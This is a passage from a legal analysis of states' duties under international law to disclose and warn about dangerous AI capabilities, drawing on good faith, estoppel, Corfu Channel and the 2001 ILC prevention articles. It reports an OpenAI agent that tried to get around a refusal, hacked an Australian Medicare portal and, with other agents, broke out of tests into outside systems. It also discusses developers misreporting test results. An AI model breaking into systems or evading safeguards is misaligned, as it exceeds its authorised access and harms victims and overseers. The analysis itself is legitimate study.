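Three judges dissented on this point. Judge Ajibola, whom Nigeria had appointed for the case, called Cameroon's conduct "surreptitious" in his opinion (International Court of Justice, 1998). He thought that Cameroon should have notified Nigeria formally, perhaps by a diplomatic note, because the two countries were neighbours. This is a sensible view of how neighbours should behave, but it does not identify a rule that Cameroon broke.

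Good faith can require notice when a legal relationship already exists. In 1984, the International Court of Justice said that a state must give reasonable notice before withdrawing an open-ended acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and that three days would not be enough. When Nigeria tried to use this against Cameroon, the Court replied that a new acceptance is different because only withdrawal takes away a right that other states already have. By the same reasoning, if State A had accepted an open-ended duty to share results with State B, it could not quietly stop sending them, because State B might take the silence to mean that no model had done anything alarming.

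A judgment of the ICJ formally binds only the parties and only in that case, so State B could ask the Court to reconsider an earlier ruling. When Nigeria made a similar request about a 1957 ruling, the Court agreed that the ruling did not bind Nigeria but found no reason to depart from it.

### Kolb's wider theory

Kolb, a professor of international law, thinks lawyers confuse three ideas, all called good faith, that "have little to do" with each other.

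Good faith can mean a state of mind, usually honest ignorance. Kolb's example is a person who buys law books from a thief, believing that the thief owns them. The buyer's belief is a fact to be proved, and it matters only if some other rule gives it consequences. State A is in the same position as the buyer when it unknowingly forwards a false figure from D.

Lawyers also use good faith as a standard, much as they use "reasonable". For example, a rule that a state may apply its laws abroad only where it has a "bona fide link" to the matter would mean the same if it said "reasonable link". A standard helps lawyers apply a rule to varied facts. Good faith might therefore help to decide whether State A took too long to forward a report that it had promised to send "promptly", but the duty to send the report would still come from the promise.

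The third idea is good faith as a general principle of law, and here Kolb goes further than the ICJ. He gives the principle three main parts: it protects legitimate expectations created by a state's conduct, forbids the abuse of rights, and prevents a state from profiting from its own wrong. He considers the protection of expectations the most important. It can produce new obligations "even outside the formal consent of both" parties, because the law attaches consequences to a state's conduct regardless of what the state meant to agree to.

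Kolb's reason is that states increasingly need to cooperate, and a legal system based only on consent leaves them exposed to each other's changes of mind. He reads the *Nuclear Tests* judgment as an application of this idea. That reading is plausible, since the Court wrote a good deal about trust, but a state may lead others to rely on it without intending to bind itself. For example, State A might publish a capability report that it does not intend as a legal commitment, knowing that State B will act on it. State B probably has no claim under the Court's 1974 test, but it might under Kolb's theory.

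His best example is the *Port of Portendick* arbitration of 1843. A French minister told the British ambassador in Paris that France had no intention of closing Portendick, a West African port under French control. Riots broke out some months later, and France blockaded the port. British traders who didn't know about the blockade sent ships there and lost money. The arbitrator accepted that France was entitled to close the port but held it liable for failing to notify Britain. Because of the earlier assurance, Britain could reasonably trust that the port was open.

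This is closer to a capability report than the French promise about nuclear tests is. The minister described France's present intentions, and when that description later became untrue, France had to say so. In effect, France breached a duty to correct. State B could argue that State A likewise must send a correction in version four of the invented case once it learns of the June result.

One arbitration from 1843 is a thin basis for a modern duty, though. The French minister also spoke about something entirely within France's control, so Britain could treat his words as an assurance. If State A merely forwards a developer's test result, it gives an assurance only in a weak sense. State B's claim would be stronger if State A had written that hospitals needed no extra protection.

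Kolb's theory and the Court's 1988 sentence conflict less than they seem to. The Court held that good faith is not a source of obligation *in itself*, and Kolb agrees that the principle mostly works through narrower doctrines that apply it to particular situations. A state that pleads only good faith is likely to lose, as Honduras and Nigeria did, but one that meets the conditions of a narrower doctrine may win. The remaining question is whether any of these doctrines covers a false statement about an AI model.

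### Estoppel and silence

Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear position when another state has relied on that position to its cost. Acquiescence is the version for silence, in which a state that knew its interests were at stake, and should have objected, loses the right to object later. Kolb treats both as applications of good faith, and he has strong ICJ cases to support him:

- In 1906 the King of Spain, acting as arbitrator, settled a boundary dispute between Honduras and Nicaragua. Nicaragua congratulated Honduras and thanked the King, then challenged the award six years later. The Court held in 1960 that it was too late.
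- Norway enforced an unusual system of maritime boundaries for decades. Britain knew about it and did not protest for more than sixty years. In 1951 the Court held that this long silence would in any case allow Norway to enforce the system against Britain.
- In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, Siam, now Thailand, had long accepted a boundary map that departed from the governing treaty. It could no longer dispute the boundary with Cambodia.

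These rulings show that conduct can change a state's legal position without a new treaty, so Kolb is right that formal consent isn't the only thing that matters. They are less useful against a state that lies, because estoppel holds a state to what it said, whether or not it was true. If State A told State B that the model succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, estoppel might stop State A from later changing that claim.

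That could matter after an attack. Suppose State B seeks compensation under some other rule, and State A replies that State B should have prepared for a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. State B could answer that State A may not blame it for believing State A's own figure. This would remove a defence, but it would not make the original lie a breach, so State B would still need the other rule to claim compensation.

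Acquiescence helps State B even less. A silent state loses its own right to object, and only if it could and should have spoken. State B would therefore have to show that State A had a duty to speak, which is what it is trying to establish. The doctrine could even work against State B if it received vague reports for years, understood what they left out and never complained. But State B should not lose its rights by failing to object to something it didn't know, whereas Britain knew about Norway's boundaries.

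A 1984 arbitration over Westland Helicopters went further than these cases, finding that a failure to say something had created an obligation. Four states had set up an organisation without expressly excluding their own liability for its debts. Relying on general principles of law and good faith, the arbitrators held that outsiders who dealt with the organisation could therefore count on the four states to pay. But Kolb reports that the award was reversed on appeal. He uses it to illustrate how lawyers develop new rules from old principles, and does not defend the result.

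Kolb's list of doctrines derived from good faith also includes a state's responsibility for appearances it has created. This doctrine seems to suit State B better than estoppel, since a misleading capability report creates a false appearance. But Kolb only lists it, and the cases he describes in detail are about assurances, boundaries, awards and debts. State B would be asking a court to extend the doctrine to a kind of statement that none of those cases involved.

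### Abuse of rights

A state abuses a right when it uses the right for a purpose the law did not intend. Kolb gives the example of Ledour, a trader who wanted to ship cattle from Ciudad Bolívar in Venezuela. The head of the customs office refused. In 1902, arbitrators found that the refusal had no legitimate reason, such as animal health, and that the president had intervened to protect a competing business in which he had an interest. They held Venezuela responsible.

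An agreement to share AI test results will almost certainly allow a state to withhold information that would endanger its security, such as attack methods. If State A used this exception to hide an embarrassing score and protect D's sales, it would be doing much the same as the customs office. The doctrine of abuse of rights gives State B grounds to question State A's national security claim, although State B may have difficulty getting access to the documents that would prove the abuse.

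The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how negotiators can write a duty of good faith into a treaty. Article 300 requires the parties to fulfil their obligations in good faith and to exercise their rights without abusing them. Kolb explains that the drafters could not settle every conflict of interest in detail, so they used the clause to let later decision-makers resolve the rest case by case. Negotiators of an AI treaty will have the same difficulty with secrecy exceptions, because no one can list in advance every result that a state may properly withhold.

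Without an agreement, abuse of rights is a weak argument for disclosure. A state is ordinarily free to keep information to itself, and State B would have to show that State A misused this freedom, for instance by staying silent to harm State B. Kolb suggests that Article 2(2) of the Charter could one day support a duty to act transparently. But he is thinking mainly of the UN's own organs, and he presents the duty as one that lawyers might develop when a practical need arises, not one that states already owe each other.

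### Lying and silence

Lying and silence need separate treatment, as do statements made within a legal relationship and those made outside one. For good faith to govern a statement, the relationship must also cover the statement's subject. If State A and State B have a fishing treaty, they owe each other good faith in fishing matters, but a false statement about AI would not breach that duty.

When states have a relationship that covers a subject, deceit about it breaches good faith, and silence often does too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. According to Burroughs in *Good Faith*, Mohammed Bedjaoui, who presided over the ICJ when it gave its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, said that this includes a general obligation to inform and communicate, and rules out fraud and deceit. He was speaking at a conference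 organised by disarmament groups, so his statement carries much less weight than a judgment, but it shows how much a distinguished judge was willing to find in the words "good faith" in a treaty.

A dispute over dams on the Danube arose after Hungary abandoned its part of a joint project and tried to end the 1977 treaty behind it. According to the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2003), the Court found the treaty still in force and required Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith and take all necessary measures to achieve the treaty's objectives. The Court did not rule on honesty, but neither state could have met this obligation using falsified measurements of the river.

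Without a relevant relationship, good faith does not require a state to disclose what it knows, as *Cameroon v. Nigeria* makes clear. A state that knows of a serious danger to its neighbours might still owe them a warning under a different rule.

A lie outside any relationship is the least settled case. State B's advocate could argue that the ICJ has refused only to make states volunteer information, and that a duty not to lie is much lighter because a state can always comply by saying nothing. This distinction is reasonable, and the Court has not rejected it. But the Court's 1988 statement that good faith cannot create an obligation where none exists is not limited to cases of silence, and it is difficult to see why a duty not to lie should be an exception.

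The law of war also suggests that international law has no general ban on deceit. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids perfidy, which includes killing an enemy by pretending to surrender. Kolb traces this ban to good faith. The victim lowers their guard because the law protects people who surrender, and the attacker exploits that trust. Yet the same article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, which do not exploit the enemy's trust in a legal protection. Friendly governments may expect more honesty from each other than enemies do in war.

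### State A's report to State B

Most of the answers would change if State A and State B signed a binding agreement in which each promised to send the other, within 30 days, any dangerous-capability test results it received from its developers.

| What State A does | With no agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards D's false figure, believing it | No breach | Probably no breach |
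| Receives the 6 in 10 and reports 1 in 10 | Probably no breach of good faith alone | Breach |
| Receives both figures and sends only the lower one | Probably no breach of good faith alone | Breach |
| Sends nothing | No breach of good faith | Breach, if it received a result |
| Learns that its earlier figure is misleading and does not correct it | Arguable breach if it gave an assurance, as in *Portendick* | Probably a breach |

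The agreement gives State B little protection if State A is honest but D is not. State A promised to forward results, and it did. Good faith would not also require it to check them, because that would be a new and expensive obligation that State B could have asked for but didn't. State A would have a weaker case if its own experts had told it that D's test was suspiciously weak. Forwarding the number without their warning would comply with the wording of the clause but defeat its purpose.

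Good faith adds the most when an earlier figure needs correcting. If D sends State A the new figure in June, the clause covers it, because it is a test result that State A has received. But State A might hear about it from an employee of D, without a formal result. A literal reading of the clause would then require nothing, but a good-faith reading, in light of the clause's purpose of letting State B prepare, should at least prevent State A from leaving in place a number it knows to be misleading. State A could meet this duty without revealing its source by telling State B to stop relying on the March figure.

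Governments have so far preferred non-binding texts for AI, and a non-binding memorandum would leave State B little better off than no agreement. State B could use it to show that State A knew State B would rely on its figures, which would help with estoppel and under Kolb's theory. But State A would answer that both governments deliberately chose not to create obligations, so State B could never legitimately have expected a legal right to the truth.

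## When a state must warn other states of a risk

The clearest duty to warn in international law comes from a case about sea mines. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. The ships were in Albanian waters, on a route that Britain regarded as safe because Allied navies had swept it for mines.

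Britain sued Albania, and the ICJ ruled in 1949. The Court never established who had laid the mines. It inferred that Albania must have known about them, and it held that this knowledge obliged Albania to notify shipping in general and to warn the British ships as they approached. Albania had time to warn the ships, because its lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court later ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000.

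In the Corfu Channel case, no treaty between Albania and the United Kingdom required Albania to warn ships of the mines in its waters, and the Hague Convention of 1907 on mines applied only in wartime. The International Court of Justice based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", the "freedom of maritime communication", and the rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

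State B can rely on this duty to speak even without an earlier agreement, which it could not do with good faith. But the duty arose from Albania's knowledge of a danger already in place. A mine explodes when a ship touches it, whereas Developer D's model does not harm State B's hospitals unless someone uses it against them or it escapes during a test. State A could therefore argue that, even if it knew everything about the model, it knew of a capability and not of a danger. That argument would be much weaker if State A also knew that criminals had obtained the model.

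### Due diligence

A state that doesn't know about a danger may still be at fault for not knowing. Due diligence is the standard of care a state must meet in preventing people and companies under its control from harming other states. The International Law Commission (2001) described it in 19 articles, with commentary, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state. Governments have not turned them into a treaty, so they are not binding by themselves, although the ICJ has since recognised parts of their content as customary international law.

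Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm, or at least to minimise the risk. A state that took proper care has not breached this duty, even if the harm happens. The Commission described the right degree of care as that of "a good Government", with adequate laws and enough staff to monitor what goes on. It expects more care where the activity is more dangerous and where the state is richer, and it expects states to keep up with new technology. A wealthy state that hosts the leading AI developers would be held to the highest degree of care.

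The activity that creates the risk can be entirely private. After pollution from the chemical company Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. A state also can't excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. During the American Civil War, British shipyards supplied warships to the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. The tribunal in the later arbitration criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. By the same reasoning, State A can't simply reply that its regulator has no legal power to ask D for test records.

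### What the 2001 articles require

Article 7 requires State A to base any authorisation of a risky activity on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad. The Commission expected operators normally to carry out the assessment themselves under state guidelines, as D does when it tests its own model. But it also presumed the state would designate an authority to evaluate the result and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If State A's regulator reviews D's test and endorses the figure of 1 in 10, the conclusion becomes State A's as well as D's, which a promise merely to forward results would not achieve.

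If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires State A to notify State B in good time and to send the assessment with the "available technical and all other relevant information" behind it. According to the commentary, this covers both the raw data and the analysis that State A relied on. A percentage alone would therefore not be enough. In version two of the invented case, State B would see from the full data how weak D's second test was. State A must also share data that becomes available after the first notification, which would include the June result in version four.

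State A must then wait up to six months for State B's response before it authorises the activity. State B can insist on consultations but cannot veto the activity.

Article 11 applies when a state sends no notification. State B can ask State A to apply Article 8 if it has reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk, and it must document those grounds. State A must then either notify State B or explain in writing why it need not. The Commission wanted the requesting state to have more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". State B could find this difficult to show because it has no access to the model, though it might cite published test scores or attacks that its own hospitals had recorded.

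Article 12 requires both states, for as long as the activity lasts, to share information that could help prevent harm. Each must share it quickly enough for the other to act on it, but there is no fixed timetable. The duty can outlast the activity, as when a closed nuclear plant leaves waste behind. The same problem would arise if D withdrew an AI model from sale after thieves had copied its files.

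Article 14 contains the secrecy exception, which lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets or intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances", and nothing in the article permits it to give a false figure. The Commission called the exception narrow and said that a state can still send, for example, a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. State A could thus keep the attack method secret, but it should tell State B that the model can break into networks and how much damage that might do.

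In an emergency, Article 17 requires State A to notify State B "without delay" and by the fastest means it has. According to the commentary, "without delay" means as soon as State A learns of the emergency. An emergency need not be wholly unexpected, and Article 16 requires states to prepare contingency plans, which should include early warning systems.

### How the Court has applied these duties

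In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on the river the two countries share. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint commission first, but Uruguay issued the environmental authorisations before doing so. The ICJ held that this broke the treaty. The companies had given the commission some information, but the Court said this could not replace notification by Uruguay itself.

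The Court also held that, apart from the treaty, general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. Each state decides what its assessments contain, but it must conduct them with due diligence. After authorising companies, it must also enforce its rules and monitor what they do.

Argentina failed to prove that the working mill had polluted the river. The Court therefore refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation. It held that declaring that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules was a sufficient remedy.

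The second judgment, in 2015, concerned work carried out by two states themselves. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, and Costa Rica had built a road of about 160 kilometres along its bank. The Court held that, before starting, a state must find out whether the work risks significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The Court added that the principle behind *Pulp Mills* applies to proposed activities generally, not only to industrial ones.

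Nicaragua's dredging posed no significant risk, so it needed no assessment. Costa Rica's road did pose a significant risk, and Costa Rica breached its duty by not assessing it. Having found this breach, the Court saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua. Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused significant harm, and again the only remedy for the missing assessment was a declaration of the breach.

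In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which is authoritative but not binding. It confirmed that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, which includes regulating private companies. A state that fails to control emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, may commit a wrongful act of its own. It may have to stop the conduct and repair the damage if the causal link is sufficiently direct and certain. The Court also expected states to seek the scientific information they need to judge the risk, as far as their capabilities allow.

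Some of the 2001 articles therefore have firm support in custom, and others have little.

| Duty in the 2001 articles | Standing in customary law |
|---|---|
| Due diligence to prevent significant harm (Article 3) | Established, at least for environmental harm |
| Assessment before authorisation (Article 7) | Established since 2010; each state sets the contents |
| Notification of a confirmed risk (Article 8) | Established since 2015, where it is needed to decide on precautions |
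| Sending all the underlying data (Article 8) | Uncertain |
| Waiting six months for a reply (Article 8) | Not established |
| Continuing exchange of information (Article 12) | Partly supported by duties to cooperate and to monitor |
| Withholding secrets (Article 14) | Common in treaties; its limits in custom are uncertain |
| Immediate notice of an emergency (Article 17) | Strongly supported for environmental emergencies, and by *Corfu Channel* where the state knows of the danger |

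### Harm through software

Article 1 limits the 2001 articles to harm caused through "physical consequences". The Commission explained that it wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy. An attack that turns off a hospital's ventilators is very different from such policies, and Article 2 defines harm to include harm to persons.

The commentary creates a further difficulty for State B because it requires the activity itself to have a physical quality, from which the consequences follow "in response to a natural law". If software met this test just because it runs on electricity and silicon, so would a central bank's change to its interest rate, which is also made on a computer, and the words "physical consequences" would exclude nothing.

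The commentary's own example of a weapons stockpile is more helpful. The stockpile is not within the articles merely because its owner might use the weapons in war, since that depends on a later decision, but it can be within them because explosives sometimes go off by accident. A criminal using D's model to attack a hospital is like the owner using the weapons in war, while the model breaking out of a test and attacking the hospital without anyone's instruction is like an accidental explosion. State B could reply that the commentary refers to an "intervening policy decision", and that a criminal's choice isn't a policy. The reply has some force, but the articles still fit accidents better than misuse. This weakens State B's position, because capability reports are largely about what a malicious user could do.

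State B can also rely on other rules of international law, which Article 18 leaves unaffected. The *Corfu Channel* principle covers acts contrary to the rights of other states and does not mention physical consequences. The 2015 judgment also uses the broad word "activities". But all the Court's modern rulings on prevention concern the environment, so State B would be asking the Court to extend them to software for the first time.

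### How much risk is enough

The risk must also be significant. The Commission defined this as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious", and considered the probability and magnitude of harm together. Both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster therefore qualify. The Commission set no numerical threshold, so whether a risk is significant depends on the facts of each case.

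The invented case shows why an honest report matters here. Suppose there is a 5% chance this year that an attacker will use D's model five times against a particular hospital in State B. With the true success rate of 6 in 10, the chance of at least one successful attack is about $0.05 \times 0.99$, or 5%. With the reported rate of 1 in 10, it is $0.05 \times 0.41$, or 2%. Neither is high, so whether State A must notify State B depends largely on how bad an attack would be and how many hospitals are exposed. But the lower figure could lead State A to conclude, sincerely but wrongly, that it had nothing to notify.

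### Which states to warn

A polluted river flows through known countries, but anyone with an internet connection may be able to use an AI model or fall victim to it, so nearly every state could claim to be "likely to be affected". The 2001 articles apply even between states that don't share a border. But a duty to send every government the full data on every model would be unworkable, and State A has good reason not to trust some of those governments.

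The Commission anticipated part of this problem. A state that cannot identify everyone at risk beforehand must notify the others once it learns who they are. When information matters to many states, they can exchange it through an international organisation. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania owed a general notice to shipping and a specific warning to the approaching ships. This suggests that State A could publish a general warning that D's model can attack hospital networks, and send more detail to a state whose hospitals use the software that the model is best at breaking.

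A general notice about a model could also help attackers, unlike a chart of a minefield. State A might therefore give hospitals some time to prepare before publishing the notice.

### Avoiding the duty by not testing

Article 8 covers only "available" information, which the Commission explained as information that someone has developed in relation to the activity. A state with no test results seems to have nothing to send. State A might therefore be tempted to leave D's model untested, or to tell D it would rather not see the results.

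The other duties largely prevent this. Article 3 requires states to take steps continually to identify dangerous activities. The commentary defines risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen, so an activity may be risky even if those responsible underestimated the risk or were unaware of it. For example, Costa Rica did not assess the risk from its road, so it had no confirmed risk to report to Nicaragua, but it was still in breach for failing to make the assessment.

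A state can still end up knowing less about a risk than it should. The 2015 order of steps begins with a preliminary look at whether there is a significant risk, and a state that decides there is none can stop there. That decision would have been easy to defend when models could barely write a working program, but it is much harder to defend for a model of the same kind as others that have already broken into real systems.

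If the test was weak, as in version two, State A would have an assessment, and the Court leaves its contents to State A. But a regulator that accepts a single figure from D without asking about tools or time has probably not exercised due diligence. Asking might have revealed the record of D's first test, which D has. State B could argue that this record counts as "available" because D developed it in relation to the activity, even though State A has never seen it. On a more cautious reading, State A can't transmit a record it doesn't have, but a good government would have made D hand it over.

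The weakness of the remedy matters more than any of these gaps. When Uruguay and Costa Rica skipped a required procedural step, the International Court of Justice only declared that they had broken the law. A government that expects the same remedy may decide that such a declaration would harm it less than disclosing an alarming test result.

### The case for a wider duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already imposes a much greater duty on states than this, which is to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They treat it as a general principle of law and combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires states both to refrain from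 killing people and to protect them from threats to their lives.

The argument does not depend on physical consequences or on a confirmed risk. If it is right, a state could not wait for proof that a model was catastrophic before acting, and it could hardly regulate without requiring developers to disclose what their models can do. The 2001 articles offer some support, since they count a low probability of disaster as a significant risk and their commentary says that prevention can involve taking precautions before the science is certain. The 2025 climate opinion also treats precaution as part of due diligence.

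The first difficulty is that precaution may not be binding law in its own right. The ICJ has used it to interpret other duties but has not clearly declared it a free-standing rule. In *Pulp Mills*, the court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to the treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof because of it, so Argentina still had to prove its case. State B would face the same problem with less evidence, since Argentina could at least take samples from the river.

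Patients in State B's hospitals may not be able to invoke the right to life against another state, because human rights treaties mainly require a state to protect people within its own territory or jurisdiction, and these patients are outside both. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states must also consider activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. This would help State B considerably, but the Committee's interpretations don't bind states, and the United States has long disputed that the treaty applies outside its territory.

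A duty to regulate, if one exists, would not by itself require a state to inform anyone. State A could respond to an extinction risk by banning D's most dangerous experiments and telling State B nothing. Silence might even be the more cautious choice if the information would help others build the same model. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make a serious case that states may not ignore catastrophic risks, but a duty to warn other governments would need a further argument, and the 2015 judgment is better authority for it. Their case is also about extinction, so it is less useful to a government worried about a risk to one hospital.

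### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

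The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age used them to reconstruct who learned what, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public |
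| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

In the email, OpenAI described what the model had done on the server and said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The contents were reasonably good for a first notice, but the email came too late, about four weeks after OpenAI learned of the breach. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform even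 with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

None of this by itself shows a breach of international law, because the duty to warn falls on states and OpenAI is a company. The likely state of origin is the United States, where OpenAI is based, so the question is whether the United States owed Australia a warning.

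Under *Corfu Channel*, the United States would have had a duty to warn Australia only if it knew of the risk. The Australian documents show what OpenAI and the Australian government knew, but little about what Washington knew. If American officials learned of the breach only when Australia did, they had nothing to pass on. If OpenAI told them in August, they would have known about a security flaw in a foreign government's server, which was not fixed until 15 September. Even then, the comparison with a minefield would be strained, because the agent had finished its task and the remaining danger was that someone else might find the same flaw.

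The harm was also small. Services Australia rated the impact "low", and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Reading statistics and file names is hard to describe as the kind of real detrimental effect on health, industry or property that the International Law Commission had in mind, and even harder to describe as a physical consequence. On these facts, an international duty to warn probably did not arise.

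Australia would do better to complain about supervision. Under the 2001 articles, a state's duties depend on the risk an activity carries, and the harm it caused is only evidence of that risk. OpenAI was running agents with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and one of them tried to get around a refusal. An agent that did the same to a hospital's control system could have killed people. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then, a careful government had good reason to ask what else the agents had entered and to make sure that the victims were told promptly. OpenAI did carry out such a review, and it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Whether the United States required any of this is a separate question from whether customary international law obliged it to.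 The second question is open because no court has decided whether due diligence covers this kind of software risk.

The case also shows that a warning can fail after it arrives. The Prime Minister's office heard of OpenAI's email nine days after it was sent. The commentary on the 2001 articles assumes that states will notify each other through diplomatic channels, and recommends national contact points for emergencies. A message from one government to another would probably not have sat in an inbox for public tips, as OpenAI's email did. OpenAI was faster after a later hack, telling the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

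### The US-China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for this kind of warning. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The White House referred to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government used the term "AI incidents". The two countries also created a separate dialogue on risks and benefits.

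The announcement gave no date for the channel to open, and didn't define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way and that the two countries were establishing the channel. His wording suggests that the channel was not yet operating.

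In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. A breach like the Medicare one could meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which would probably exclude a breach like the Medicare one. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold.

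The channel between the two states is weak evidence of customary law. The conduct of two states is not a general practice, however important they are to AI, and neither has said that it believes the law already required it to warn the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

An incident channel would also cover only part of what State B needs. It would serve roughly the same purpose as Article 17, which applies once something has gone wrong. A test in which D's model succeeds 6 times out of 10 is not an incident, because nobody has attacked anything. Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. That might improve the tests, but it is not a promise to share the results.

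## Whether a company itself can owe the duty

OpenAI's slow warning to Australia probably broke no rule of international law, because the duty to warn falls on states. Most false statements that a developer could make to a foreign government would probably not break one either. A developer may still owe a foreign state the truth under a contract or a national law. International law does sometimes penalise companies for lying, as when investment tribunals have denied treaty protection to companies that deceived their host governments.

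### Why international law rarely binds companies

Companies have few duties under international law because states have imposed few, but states could impose more. In 1949 the ICJ advised that the United Nations could bring an international claim although it is not a state, and explained that the subjects of a legal system need not all have the same rights.

Iran granted the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company an oil concession in 1933 and nationalised the industry in 1951. The British government argued that the concession was also a kind of treaty, because it had settled a dispute between the two governments. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. By the same reasoning, a letter in which Developer D promised State B accurate test results would not be a treaty, even if State B's foreign minister countersigned it.

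Treaties can create exceptions, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does for companies that explore the deep seabed. These companies work under contracts with the International Seabed Authority, and the Convention requires them to give the Authority the data it needs. The Authority can fine a contractor that breaks its contract. This is a useful model for a direct reporting duty, but it works because states first agreed that nobody may mine the deep seabed without the Authority's permission. No international body has that kind of control over the training of AI models.

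Canada's Supreme Court left open the possibility of another exception in 2020. Eritrean workers claimed that Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, was complicit in forced labour at a mine in Eritrea. Nevsun argued that customary international law does not apply to companies, but a majority of the judges refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether Nevsun was liable. However, the claims concerned slavery, torture and forced labour, which are among the gravest wrongs in international law and far more serious than misstating a test result.

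### What the UN expects of companies

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles say that companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm that their business may do to human rights, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and telling others about it. This resembles the due diligence that states owe each other, but it is not a legal duty. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that companies are guided by the principles but not bound by international law, and that their human rights commitments are not internationally enforceable.

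Principle 21 comes closest to a rule about capability reports. Under it, a company whose operations risk severe harm should report formally on how it deals with that risk and give outsiders enough information to judge whether its response is adequate, though it may protect legitimate commercial secrets. An attack on a hospital can kill patients, so D's model plausibly creates such a risk, and a report that leaves out the successful test would fall well short of the principle. But the Guiding Principles expressly create no new obligations under international law, so D would have ignored a widely accepted standard without breaking a rule that State B could enforce.

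Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sees the standard becoming law. UN News (2025) reports that he pointed to courts in countries including Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States that had found companies accountable for human rights abuses linked to their business. These rulings are a real change, but they rest mostly on national law. Türk also supports the negotiations towards a binding international instrument, according to UN Bahrain. States began negotiating a treaty on business and human rights in 2014, and they would have less need for one if existing rules already bound companies.

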